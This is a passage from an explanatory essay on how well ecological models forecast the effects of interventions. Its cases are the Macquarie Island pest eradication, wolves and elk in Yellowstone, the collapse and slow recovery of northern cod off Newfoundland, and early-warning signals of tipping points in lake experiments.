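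How to judge the 1988 forecast depends on the same dispute. Brothers and Copson assumed that rabbit control would continue. If rabbits increased because control failed, they were wrong about the conditions rather than about how the ecosystem works. If rabbits would have multiplied even with the virus at full strength, the forecast missed the cats' role in limiting them, which is a structural error.

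### Removing rabbits, rats and mice together

The parks service next set out to eradicate the island's three remaining introduced mammals. Ben Raymond of the Australian Antarctic Division and colleagues published a forecast in early 2011, before the main poisoning began. Their qualitative model described which species affect which others, but not by how much. Even some of those links were uncertain, so they combined the results of many possible models.

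ACAP's *Modelling the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (2011), from the international agreement that protects albatrosses and petrels, reproduces the modellers' summary. Removing all three mammals (rabbits, rats and mice) would allow the tall tussock and the seabirds to recover, while removing only one or two would generally leave native species under pressure. The models also showed that mice might survive and that redpolls and starlings, which are not native to the island, might multiply. Pyper, in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight*, reports that mice survived in nearly half of the scenarios that targeted all three mammals. Rats were thought to suppress mice on parts of the island, so killing the rats could help any mice that the poison missed.

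Bad weather stopped a first attempt in 2010 after it had covered only about 8% of the island. In February 2011, staff released a different rabbit virus, which killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, and from May to July helicopters spread poisoned bait over the whole island. Hunters with dogs then found only a handful of surviving rabbits. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) reports that teams searched more than 92,000 kilometres on foot before the parks service declared in 2014 that all three species were gone. The project cost about A$20 million. The bait also killed native birds, and staff collected 1,464 carcasses of birds and target animals after the 2011 drops.

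Tussock, megaherbs and several petrels have since recovered strongly, as the models predicted. These recoveries were easy to predict because rabbits ate the plants and rats ate the birds. Nobody tried removing only one or two species, so the comparison with that option remains untested. The eradication of the mice doesn't show that the warning about them was wrong, because either outcome is compatible with a prediction of close to even odds. The warning may still have helped managers prepare for surviving mice. Springer's review of the early recovery does not mention redpolls or starlings.

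Stream invertebrates were slow to return, even after the vegetation had regrown. *Slow recovery of stream invertebrates on subantarctic Macquarie Island* reports an average of 11.6 kinds of invertebrate per site in 1992, when rabbits were scarce, and 7.4 to 8.4 in 2008 and 2010, after the overgrazing.

### Wolves and elk in Yellowstone

In Yellowstone, people restored a predator instead of removing one. Wolves had disappeared from the park by the 1930s, and cougars probably had too. *Linking individual bioenergetics to ecosystem dynamics with integral projection models* (Bonnaffé, Muraro and colleagues, 2026) summarises what then happened to the elk in the north of the park. Between 1935 and 1968, hunters in Montana killed about 43,700 elk, mostly near the park boundary. Rangers, worried about overgrazing, shot or relocated another 26,200. The park ended its own removals in 1969, and the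 herd grew to about 19,000 by 1994. Park managers reintroduced wolves between 1995 and 1997, and the herd later fell to a few thousand.

The decline cannot be attributed to wolves alone. In 1994 the herd had been growing for 25 years and was at its recorded peak, so it might have shrunk even without wolves, because of food shortage or a hard winter. Hunters continued to kill elk that left the park. Bears also prey on elk, and cougars had begun to do so again in the 1980s, before the wolves arrived. Drought and wildfire affected the elk's food. Comparing the herd before and after 1995 does not separate the effect of the wolves from these other influences.

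Researchers cannot compare Yellowstone with a park that had the same winters, hunters and bears but no wolves, because no such park exists. Other elk herds are imperfect substitutes because they differ in climate, hunting and predators. A model can replace the missing comparison only if it includes the causes other than wolves and represents the strength of their effects correctly.

Wolves affect plants less directly, through elk. Elk eat young aspen and willow until the plants grow out of reach, so fewer elk should mean more tall trees and shrubs. Both plants show signs of regrowth, but willows also need wet ground, which varies with drought and beaver dams. Researchers can separate the effects of browsing and water by fencing elk out of some plots, damming the stream beside others, leaving some alone, and repeating each treatment. Like the rabbit fences on Macquarie, these plots can show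 how browsing affects plants, but not how much of the change in browsing is due to wolves. Bringing wolves back may also fail to reverse all the changes that occurred in their absence, if the vegetation shows hysteresis.

### A model that reproduces the wolves' return

Bonnaffé and colleagues built a model of this ecosystem and calibrated it with counts of elk, bison, wolves and cougars made since the mid-1990s. It also includes willow, aspen, grass, soil nutrients and the organisms that decompose dead matter. For each animal species and for willow and aspen, the model tracks how many individuals there are of each body mass:

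number at a given mass next year = survivors that grow to that mass + young born at that mass

Food limits growth and reproduction, and each additional predator in the park lowers an animal's chance of surviving predation. If a single wolf has a chance d of killing a particular elk in a year, the elk's chance of surviving N wolves that year is (1 − d)^N. With d = 0.002 and 100 wolves, about 82% of elk survive the wolves each year. In the full model, d falls as an elk gets heavier.

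In the microcosm models, all the interaction numbers had to be estimated from the counts. Bonnaffé and colleagues instead took starting values for 144 parameters from 77 published sources, and their calibration discourages values far from these. This rules out many of the combinations that would fit the counts for the wrong reasons. However, the species would not coexist in the model until the team cut each one's energy requirement for survival to an eighth of the initial estimate. The team's proposed explanation is that the model may lose too much food between capture and digestion. A correction that large suggests a structural error somewhere in the energy budget, even if the resulting populations look realistic.

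The model also leaves out hunting, although the team lists it as a possible cause of the elk decline. This omission could distort forecasts of an intervention. Suppose 82% of elk survive the wolves each year and 90% of those survive the hunters, so about 74% survive both. A model without hunters can match that figure by raising d from 0.002 to about 0.003. It would fit the past equally well, but it would predict that removing the wolves raises survival to 100%, when the true figure would be 90%. If the calibration instead attributed the hunters' kills to age or hunger, the model would estimate the wolves' effect more accurately but miss the effect of any change in hunting rules.

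The team judged the model partly by whether removing and then restoring predators in it produced broadly the same changes as those recorded in the park. The model passed this test, reproducing the known indirect benefit of predators for willow and aspen. This is much weaker evidence than a correct forecast made in 1994 would be, because the modellers already knew what had happened.

Less obviously, the model predicts that bison decline when wolves and cougars disappear and recover when the predators return. The likely reason is that elk and bison eat the same grass, so predators help bison by reducing the number of elk. Indirect effects like this can reverse a simple prediction. Bison have increased in northern Yellowstone in recent years, but wolves, cougars, elk and the weather were all changing at the same time. A better test would be to publish two forecasts of bison numbers before the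 next large change in wolf numbers, one from this model and one from a model in which elk and bison do not compete.

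## Northern cod: forecasts that set the catch, and a recovery that did not come on time

Fisheries scientists forecast the effect of an intervention whenever they advise a government on a quota. They estimate how many fish there are and how many the fleet can take, and later data show how accurate they were. In the 1980s, scientists badly overestimated the stock of northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador in eastern Canada. When the Canadian government closed the fishery in 1992, it expected the cod to recover within two years, but the closure lasted until 2024.

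### How a stock assessment becomes a quota

Nobody can count all the cod in a sea, so assessors reconstruct their numbers from the catch. They estimate the ages of sampled fish, which lets them follow a year class, all the fish born in one year, through its life. For each year they work backwards:

number at the start = number at the end + number caught + number that died of other causes

Myers, Mertz and Fowlow (1997) write in *Maximum population growth rates and recovery times for Atlantic cod, Gadus morhua* that assessors usually treat the recorded catch as exact and assume a constant rate of natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing. For cod the accepted rate was 0.2, at which about 82% of adults would survive a year without fishing.

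The number alive at the end of the latest year is still unknown. If boats take 20 million fish from one year class in each of four years and 20 million are left, the calculation gives a starting number of about 167 million. If 40 million are left, it gives about 211 million. Doubling the final number raises the starting number by only 27%, so an assessment is more reliable about past numbers than about the present number, which the quota depends on.

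Assessors therefore need other evidence of how many fish are alive now. One index comes from a research survey, which tows a net in a standard way each year and records the catch per tow. Another is the commercial catch rate, the amount fishing boats catch for a given effort. The assessors adjust their estimate of current numbers until the reconstructed stock matches these indices, then apply a target fishing rate. Canada's usual target, called F0.1, meant catching about 20% of the fishable cod each year, according to the Government of Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992). If the assessors overestimate the stock by 50%, a quota meant to take 20% of the fish takes 30%.

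### The assessments of the 1980s

Catches of northern cod peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, when foreign fleets took most of the fish, and fell to about 140,000 tonnes by 1978. In 1977, Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles, cut foreign quotas and chose a target fishing rate 20% below F0.1 to let the stock rebuild. By 1983, assessors thought it had, and advised fishing at F0.1 the following year.

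*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, 1990) explains what went wrong. All three worked for the department that assessed the stock, and two of them had written the 1987 assessment. Throughout the early and mid-1980s, the survey indicated a smaller stock than the commercial catch rates did. Assessors usually chose a number about midway between the two, because they had no grounds for trusting one more than the other. Their statistical criteria for the best fit did not resolve this, since each favoured a different answer.

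The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Baird and colleagues later concluded that part of this rise came from a more efficient fleet rather than more fish. Catch rates can also stay high while a stock shrinks, because skippers look for dense shoals. The offshore trawlers worked mainly in winter, when cod gathered to spawn. If half the shoals disappear but a skipper can still find one, an hour's trawling may catch as many fish as before.

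The 1986 survey then found far more cod than those of 1984 and 1985. The stock could not have grown that fast, so the assessors inferred that the earlier surveys had missed cod. Their evidence was that the water near the seabed had been unusually cold in those years and that survey catches of some flatfish had also fallen, although few boats fished for them. The assessors were probably right, but the 1986 figure was much too high, and it strongly influenced the 1987 assessment.

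That assessment put the cod aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes and the F0.1 catch for 1988 at about 290,000 tonnes. The government set a quota of 266,000 tonnes. By 1990, with three more years of data and a less subjective method of calibration, the assessors had cut the 1986 estimate to about 60% of its earlier value, or roughly 0.9 million tonnes. The quota was 18% of the original estimate but 30% of the revised one.

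The assessors had already lowered their estimate of the F0.1 catch to 125,000 tonnes in early 1989. The government cut that year's quota by 12%, far less than the new estimate implied, to 235,000 tonnes, which the assessors calculated would keep the stock about level. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992* says that scientists recommended halving the quota and is wrong that the government ignored them, since it did make this smaller cut.

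Shelton later re-estimated the stock from survey data alone in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*. Commercial catch rates had helped inflate the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the assumed link between catch rate and stock size was a significant factor in the collapse. Blaming the catch rates alone also leaves out the misleading 1986 survey and the government's decision to keep quotas high after the assessors had found the error.

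### A two-year closure

By July 1992, the estimated weight of cod aged seven and over, roughly the spawning stock, had fallen to between 50,000 and 110,000 tonnes, about 10% of its long-term average. The Government of Canada announced a moratorium until spring 1994 and said the closure offered the only chance of a quick return to the average. That required roughly a tenfold increase in less than two years.

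The hope depended on cod that were already five or six years old and would soon be able to spawn. If few of them died, the spawning stock could grow quickly without newly hatched fish. The scientific bodies that assessed the stock had been more cautious and made no catch projections beyond 1992, because they could not tell whether a recent rise in mortality would continue.

At the accepted natural mortality rate of 0.2, about 67% of the young cod would have survived two years. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the rate for cod aged five and over peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94. At that rate, fewer than 1% would have survived two years.

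Once the existing young fish were gone, recovery depended on how fast the cod could breed. For a population growing at a steady rate r:

time to grow tenfold = ln 10 / r = 2.3 / r

Joan Roughgarden and Fraser Smith estimated in 1996 that the population's growth rate, r, was about 1 per year, which would make a tenfold recovery possible in 2.3 years. Myers and colleagues objected that this estimate came from the largest jump between consecutive surveys, and that the jump was almost entirely measurement error. They compared 20 cod populations and found that those in cold water mature late and grow slowly. They estimated r for northern cod at 0.17, a rate at which the population would double in about four years and grow tenfold in about 13.5 years. They warned that depleted Canadian cod stocks would need at least a decade with very little fishing to recover.

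The warning was correct, but for most of the next three decades the stock grew more slowly than Myers and colleagues had calculated. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada, the spawning stock reached its low point in 1995, stayed low for the rest of the 1990s, grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, and then levelled off. It has grown at about the calculated pace only recently, from an estimated 284,000 tonnes in 2022 to 542,000 tonnes in 2026.

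Such delays are common. *Marine Fish Population Collapses* (Hutchings and Reynolds, 2004) examined data from more than 230 fish populations and found that most collapsed populations changed little in size over the following 15 years.

### Why the cod did not come back sooner

Closing a fishery removes only the deaths that fishing causes. Suppose cod are dying at a total rate of 1.0, so that 37% survive each year. A closure raises survival to 82% if natural causes account for 0.2 of that rate, but only to 45% if they account for 0.8. Stocks that declined at the same rate before a closure can therefore recover very differently afterwards.

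Scientists disagree about how many of the deaths during the collapse were due to fishing and how many were natural. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996), which Myers co-wrote, concludes that increased fishing caused the decline. The standard reconstruction favours that conclusion because it fixes natural mortality at 0.2 and attributes any natural deaths above that rate to fishing. The current official model lets natural mortality vary and estimates that it rose enormously in the early 1990s. This model could make the opposite mistake and count unreported catches as natural deaths, although it includes an allowance for incomplete reporting.

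The evidence is clearer for the years after 1992, when people caught few cod. Fishing may have caused the collapse, but it cannot explain most of the deaths since then. Some fishing continued inshore, and fishing mortality fell again when the government closed an inshore fishery in 2003 and has been below 0.05 since 2004. Natural mortality has averaged 0.47 since 1995, a rate at which only about 63% of adults survive each year.

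Food shortage is the best-supported explanation for those deaths. Capelin, small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and have not returned to their former numbers. Cod mortality has been high when capelin were scarce, and in the official model, capelin availability accounts for most of the natural mortality since 2010. However, the modellers chose capelin as an input, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada says the causes of large changes in mortality are not fully understood.

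Cold water probably contributed to the collapse. In 1992, the government blamed the decline mainly on ecological factors, including the extreme cold of 1991, but admitted that nobody had measured the effect. The cold cannot explain the whole delay in recovery, since the same waters later had warm periods. Many people in the industry blame seals. Gus Etchegary, who spent his career in the fishery, told the Newfoundland radio station VOCM that seals did little harm when cod were plentiful but may keep a small stock down. This mechanism is plausible, but his account is an opinion and does not test it.

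Some populations reproduce less successfully per adult when they become small, perhaps because mates are hard to find. The cod could have been stuck in an alternative stable state only if this had happened to them. *The dynamics of fish populations at low abundance* reports that two studies in the 1990s found little evidence of this effect in fish. Northern cod have produced about 80% as many young since 2015 as they did before 1990, so poor reproduction is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to recovery in recent years.

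The surviving cod may also have differed genetically from earlier cod. Heavy fishing favours fish that breed before they are caught, and *Life history consequences of overexploitation to population recovery in Northwest Atlantic cod* argues that genetic change is the simplest explanation for why these cod matured earlier. Breeding early lowers a cod's chance of survival, which would slow recovery even after fishing stopped.

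These explanations also affect estimates of what Canada could have gained by acting earlier. *High cod catches could have been sustained in Eastern Canada for decades* (2021) applied a simple model to catches from 1508 to 2019 and concluded that rebuilding the stock in the 1980s would have allowed catches of about 200,000 tonnes a year. That figure depends on how a larger stock would have fared when the water turned cold and the capelin disappeared.

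### A reopening under a new yardstick

The fishery reopened in 2024 partly because the standard for judging the stock had changed. Canada classifies a stock by comparing its spawning biomass with a limit reference point, below which the stock is in the "critical zone". In 2022, VOCM reported that northern cod were still deep in that zone. The 2026 assessment, which uses a new model and a new limit, estimates that spawning biomass in 2022 was 1.2 times the new limit.

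The limit is now 40% of the spawning biomass that would support the largest sustainable catch, and the "healthy zone" starts at 80% of that biomass. Assessors calculate this biomass from estimates of natural mortality, body weight and reproduction, so the limit moves when those estimates change. If the limit falls from 400,000 to 250,000 tonnes, a stock that stays at 500,000 tonnes goes from 1.25 to 2 times the limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass alone would justify.

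*Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery*, by the conservation group Oceana Canada, goes further and says that the improvement does not reflect a meaningful increase in cod. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 assessment, which used the same model and limit for both years and estimates that the spawning stock grew by 60% between 2024 and 2026. The spawning stock is now 2.3 times the limit, with a 70% probability of being in the healthy zone.

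The data still conflict. Tagged cod returned by fishers imply less fishing mortality than the catches and surveys do, and nobody knows why. The assessors left out the tagging data since 2020, which made the estimates more stable. Like their predecessors, who chose a value between those implied by two conflicting indices, they had to decide before they understood the conflict. The assessments do not always err in the same direction, however. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) found that the model had been underestimating the spawning stock.

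In June 2026, the government raised quotas by 55%, as VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in 'Healthy Zone,' Quotas Increased* (2026) reports. The new commercial quota is 59,000 tonnes, according to Goodlede's *As Northern cod stocks rebound, Newfoundlanders are expressing cautious optimism* (2026). If total removals reach about 64,000 tonnes a year, the official projection gives a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical zone. These probabilities assume that capelin stay at their 2024–26 average, which was close to the highest level since the collapse, so they do not include the risk that capelin decline again.

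Two neighbouring stocks have not recovered. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence are at 30% of their limit. The department also reports that cod off Newfoundland's south coast have been in the critical zone since 2000.

### The forecast trap

In *The Forecast Trap*, the environmental scientist Carl Boettiger shows that managing a fishery with the model that makes the most accurate forecasts can lead to worse catches and smaller stocks than using a less accurate one. He demonstrates this with simulated fisheries, in which he knows the true equations but the manager does not.

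One example has a single fish stock and two candidate models. Each predicts how much a stock of size Y, the fish left after harvest, will grow in a year. An earlier version of *The Forecast Trap* gives the equations, without the random variation:

Model 1: growth = 2Y(1 − Y/16)

Model 2: growth = 0.5Y(1 − Y/10)

Truth: growth = 0.002Y⁴(1 − Y/10)

The manager can sustainably catch each year's growth, so the best policy is to keep the stock at the size where growth is greatest. That size is 8 in model 1 and 5 in model 2.

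| Stock left in the sea | Growth in model 1 | Growth in model 2 | True growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.9 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 1.64 |

Model 2 is much closer to the truth at both sizes, so it does better on any sensible forecast score. But true growth is greatest at a stock size of 8, as in model 1. A manager who trusts model 2 keeps the stock at 5 and catches 0.63 a year, only 38% of the 1.64 available. Model 1 greatly overestimates growth but gives the right policy, because this decision depends only on the stock size at which growth peaks.

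In Boettiger's simulation, learning from new data made the outcome worse. A simulated manager began 99% confident in model 1 and updated that belief each year. After one year, the manager was almost certain that model 2 was right. Updating between the two models reduced the value of the fishery by 58% compared with using model 1 throughout. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32%.

The manager may not notice the mistake. With 5 left in the sea, model 2 predicts a stock of 6.25 the next year, when the true figure is about 5.6, and random variation can hide that gap. Boettiger finds that observations keep appearing to confirm the model. The table suggests that the mistake could still be detected, though, because over many years the catch would average about half of what model 2 predicts.

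In a second example, a manager wants to protect cormorants while allowing people to catch striped bass and herring, but can count only the cormorants and bass. When the manager used the model that accurately forecast both, populations fell and the policy achieved 38% of the possible benefit. Using a less accurate model led to nearly the best possible result. As with the microcosms, how well the models matched the observations did not show which one was right about the intervention.

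These examples prove that the trap can occur, but they don't show that it is common. The 1980s forecasts for northern cod were not an example of it, because they were inaccurate as well as harmful. The falling reference point carries a more relevant risk, which is that managers who see a depleted stock growing slowly may conclude that it can never be large, and then fish it in a way that keeps it small. Today's low fishing rate reduces this risk somewhat, because it lets the stock grow to sizes at which an overly pessimistic model would be clearly wrong.

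### Policies that tolerate forecast errors

Boettiger draws on the fisheries scientists Daniel Schindler and Ray Hilborn, who argued in 2015 that ecosystem models are mainly useful for exploring possible futures and testing policies. They doubted that reliable forecasts would arrive in time to guide decisions. They wanted managers to look for policies that work acceptably across many possible futures, rather than the best policy for one predicted future, and to monitor the results and change course quickly. Their approach also applies to livelihoods. Shellfish flourished after the cod collapsed, but many families who had depended on cod could not switch to shellfish because they lacked permits.

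Defenders of ecosystem models reply that managers still have to set next year's catch. In *Calibrating ecosystem models to support ecosystem-based management of marine systems*, Bentley, Chagaris and colleagues (2024) note that the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea has used a food-web model, Ecopath with Ecosim, to add ecosystem information to catch advice for single species. They say such uses are recent and rare. The northern cod assessment now includes capelin, which is a similar step on a smaller scale. A model of cod alone, with natural mortality fixed at 0.2, would leave out the main reason for the slow recovery.

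Yet when Bentley and colleagues recalibrated two models already in use, the choice of calibration method affected the resulting advice. In Ecosim, a number called the vulnerability multiplier limits how much a predator can increase the death rate of its prey if the predator grows to the largest population its environment can support. The default is 2. A heavily depleted predator needs a higher value, because it must eat far more as it recovers. A modeller who keeps the default for such a stock may therefore build a weak recovery into the forecast.

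The case for tolerant policies is stronger for northern cod, because a low fishing rate protects against errors that nobody has identified. Goodlede puts the current harvest at 5–7% of the stock. If the stock were only half as large as estimated, the fleet would be taking 10–14%, still below the old 20% target. The 1988 quota had no such margin. The drawback is a smaller catch whenever the estimate is right, which matters to towns that depend on fishing.

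Policies that tolerate forecast errors still need good measurements. Boettiger suggests a rule that raises the harvest slightly if the stock has grown and otherwise reduces it, with no forecast required. In the mid-1980s, a manager who applied this rule using the commercial catch rate would have raised the quota as the stock was starting to decline. Quick reactions also depend on governments, and Canada's government kept the 1989 quota at nearly twice the F0.1 catch after learning of the error.

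If natural mortality rose as high as the current model estimates, no quota could have prevented a collapse, although lighter fishing would have left more cod when the collapse began. Canada could reduce the present risk by agreeing in advance to cut the quota whenever surveys find few capelin. This would require measuring capelin but not predicting their numbers. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has not yet defined a maximum fishing rate or a target size for the stock.

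## Lakes pushed to a tipping point on purpose

Some ecologists hope to deal with tipping points, too, by taking measurements instead of calculating a threshold from equations that may be wrong. They look for an early-warning signal, a statistical sign that the present state is losing stability. Lakes suit this research because people can change a whole small lake and leave a similar lake next to it unchanged.

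### How clear water turns turbid and stays turbid

Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, describes two self-sustaining states. In a clear lake, plants on the bottom hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients, and shelter zooplankton, tiny animals that eat algae, from fish. In a turbid lake, algae and stirred-up mud block the light that plants need. Without plants, waves and feeding fish keep stirring up the sediment, and fish eat the zooplankton that would otherwise control the algae.

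These positive feedbacks can produce hysteresis. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) dispute the theory in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, but give 50 to 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre as an example of the range in which, under the theory, a lake could be either clear or turbid. With those limits, a clear lake that receives more and more farm runoff stays clear until phosphorus reaches 200, then turns turbid. Cutting phosphorus back to 150 does not clear it, because a turbid lake is also stable at that level. It clears only below 50. According to Scheffer, managers can often clear such a lake by temporarily removing many of its fish.

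### The simplest model of a tipping point

One equation is enough to show how a clear state disappears:

dx/dt = m − x² + noise

Here x is the clarity of the water relative to a reference level, so it can be negative, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The number m is the lake's safety margin, which shrinks as nutrients rise. The noise stands for weather and other random shocks.

Without noise, clarity stops changing where x² = m, which happens at √m and −√m. Just above √m, x² exceeds m and clarity falls, while just below √m it rises, so √m is a stable state. The state at −√m is unstable, and a lake pushed below it keeps getting murkier. As m shrinks, the stable state and this threshold move together. They meet at m = 0, and when m is negative the lake turns turbid from any starting point. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation. The equation describes only the loss of the clear state,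 so a model of hysteresis would need further terms for the turbid one.

To find how fast the lake recovers from a small disturbance d, put x = √m + d into the equation:

dd/dt = m − (√m + d)² = −2√m d − d²

When d is small, d² is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks at the rate 2√m. The variance, a measure of how widely clarity fluctuates, follows from a balance. If random shocks add s² to the variance per unit of time and recovery removes 4√m times the variance, the two are equal when:

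variance = s² / (4√m)

The correlation between readings one time unit apart is e^(−2√m), since that is the share of a disturbance that remains after one unit.

| m | Stable clarity | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with m = 1 | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |

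As m falls from 1 to 0.04, recovery slows fivefold, the variance rises fivefold and the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.67. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The island's deer behave the same way. With r = 0.5, an unhunted herd recovers about half of a small loss in a year, while a herd culled by 120 a year, close to the limit of 125, recovers only a tenth.

The table also shows why a warning may come late. When half the safety margin is gone, the correlation has risen only to 0.24. An estimate from 28 daily readings has a typical error of almost 0.2, so a month of data would not be enough to distinguish that lake from a safe one.

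### Adding bass to Peter Lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the theory by tipping a real food web. Peter Lake, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, contained mostly small fish that eat zooplankton, and 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. The team added 12 bass in July 2008 and 30 more in June and July 2009. The reference was a nearby lake that was already dominated by bass, had the same weather and received no added fish.

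Earlier experiments in the same lakes, and a model of Peter Lake that the researchers had published in February 2008, implied that the extra bass would produce many young. The small fish would then hide in the shallows and form shoals before declining, larger zooplankton would take over, and the amounts of zooplankton and algae would swing up and down. This forecast was largely correct. The bass had produced about 1,300 young by late August 2009, and by mid-August 2010 the lake resembled its neighbour in small fish, zooplankton and algae. Unlike the modellers of the laboratory ciliates, the team knew from previous interventions how this food web responded to predators.

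To look for warnings, the team measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, as often as every five minutes. It calculated most of the statistics from the preceding 28 days of daily values:

| Signal in Peter Lake | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Slow fluctuations grew relative to fast ones | Late 2008, much of 2009 and the first half of 2010 |
| High variance | Most of 2009 and early 2010 |
| Recovery rate near zero | July 2009, and 2010 until late July |
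| Correlation between successive days near one | July 2009, and 2010 until late July |
| Lopsided distribution of readings (skewness) | High in 2009, rising and falling in 2010 |

The signals of slow recovery therefore appeared about 13 months before the two lakes converged. Seekell (2023), who worked on the experiment, places the tipping point in the experiment's third year and the earliest signals up to a year and a half before that. The reference lake showed no such signals, so weather is an unlikely cause.

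A manager would have had less time than these figures suggest. The small fish were already declining by July 2009, and Carpenter and colleagues say the warnings were visible while the transition was under way. Nobody tried removing the bass at that point, so the experiment does not show whether the warning came early enough to act on. Conditions were also ideal for detecting a warning, because the team pushed the lake slowly, measured it often and had a reference lake for comparison. Carpenter acknowledges in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse* that the method requires intense, continuous monitoring, which may not be practical everywhere.

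### Stopping the nutrients when the warning came

A later experiment did test whether people could act in time. In *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), researchers gradually fertilised a lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, microbes that grow like algae and can be toxic. They decided beforehand how far the variance and correlation could rise before they would stop adding nutrients. They fertilised a second lake throughout and left a third unfertilised.

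When the statistics crossed the limits, the researchers stopped fertilising the first lake. Its pigment, oxygen saturation and acidity levels quickly became similar to those in the unfertilised lake, while a large bloom developed in the lake that still received nutrients. Michael Pace, who led the study, said the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom (Samarrai 2017, *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms*).

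The two comparison lakes provided an estimate of what would have happened with a different decision, which Macquarie Island and Yellowstone lacked. However, there was only one lake per treatment, and strong hysteresis would not have produced such a quick recovery. Either the researchers stopped before the threshold or the lake had no second stable state, and the experiment cannot show which. The researchers could also cut off the nutrients at once, which farmers cannot do, and phosphorus already in a lake's sediment can keep feeding algae for years. Pace thinks it would be better to reduce nutrients from the start.

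Warnings were less regular in other fertilised lakes. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, compared six whole-lake nutrient additions, five of which caused blooms. The warnings came between one and 61 days ahead, with more signals before the larger blooms. Pace (2017), in *Lake Experiments to Test Early Warnings of Resilience Loss*, likewise reports few alarms before weak blooms. A manager who sees a warning cannot know how soon the bloom will come, and one day leaves almost no time to act.

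The two main statistics also differed in how useful they were as warnings. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* compares how often alarms went off in lakes that were and were not heading for a bloom. Alarms based on the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in the lakes heading for a bloom. Alarms based on correlation were no more frequent in those lakes for any variable measured, although both statistics rise together in the fold model.

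### Weak warnings in routine records

Most lakes are only sampled every few weeks, and have no floating sensors or untouched neighbour for comparison. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) examined such records from five well-studied lakes that had changed suddenly and stayed changed. They tested four indicators on 16 series of measurements leading up to a shift: correlation, standard deviation, skewness, and the strength of slow fluctuations relative to fast ones.

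At least one of the four indicators moved in the expected direction in 14 of the 16 series, but if the indicators had moved at random, about 15 series would have met that standard. The indicators failed in 44% of the 64 tests, and only three trends stood out clearly from those in simulated series with no approaching shift. Correlation and standard deviation rose together in five series, when chance alone would give about four. Gsell and colleagues found some trends several years before a shift, but they had no records from comparable lakes that had stayed the same, so they could not measure how often such trends appear when no shift is coming.

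*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) also covered stable lakes. The team first classified plant and animal plankton records from nine lakes by how each had changed. Only four of the 18 records looked like critical transitions, in which a small change in conditions pushes the system over a fold. Other abrupt changes seemed to have different causes, such as a sudden change in the lake's surroundings. The team calls these classifications a best guess, because observations alone cannot identify the mechanism with certainty.

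The team then tested whether each method could tell records that led up to a critical transition from those that did not. The best approach, which combines several species and adds new data year by year, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Both figures were uncertain enough that the approach may have done no better than chance. The traditional method for a single species was right only 29% of the time with yearly data. Before running these tests, the team had chosen the data preparation that worked best for lakes with a transition, which a manager watching a lake in real time could not do.

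Scheffer, who had helped to develop the idea of early warnings, responded to the results of Gsell and colleagues in the magazine Resource (2017). He said that a shift can never be predicted, because chance plays a part, but that researchers can measure whether a system is losing vitality. He and his colleagues now prefer the term "indicators of resilience". Claiming to measure resilience is weaker than claiming to warn of a shift, and harder to refute, because a lake can lose resilience without tipping.

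### False alarms and shifts without warning

Either signal can rise without any loss of stability. In the fold model, the variance depends on the shocks as well as on the safety margin, so if stormier weather raises s² fivefold, the variance also rises fivefold even though m is still 1. The correlation stays at 0.14, which is why many researchers want both statistics to rise before they raise an alarm. However, a change to longer warm and cool spells can by itself raise the correlation.

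Recovery can also slow down in a system that has no tipping point. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that the same signals precede some gradual, reversible changes. A manager who sees these signals therefore cannot conclude that a sudden collapse is coming. The signals also don't show when a change will happen or how large it will be.

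A lake can also shift without a clear warning, partly because a random shock may tip it before m reaches zero. Suppose s² is 0.04. When m is 1, clarity typically strays by 0.1 from its stable value, and the point of no return is 2 away, or 20 times as far. When m is 0.04, clarity typically strays by about 0.22, and the point of no return is only 0.4 away. An ordinary run of bad weather could then tip the lake, so even a perfect estimate of m would not give the date of the shift.

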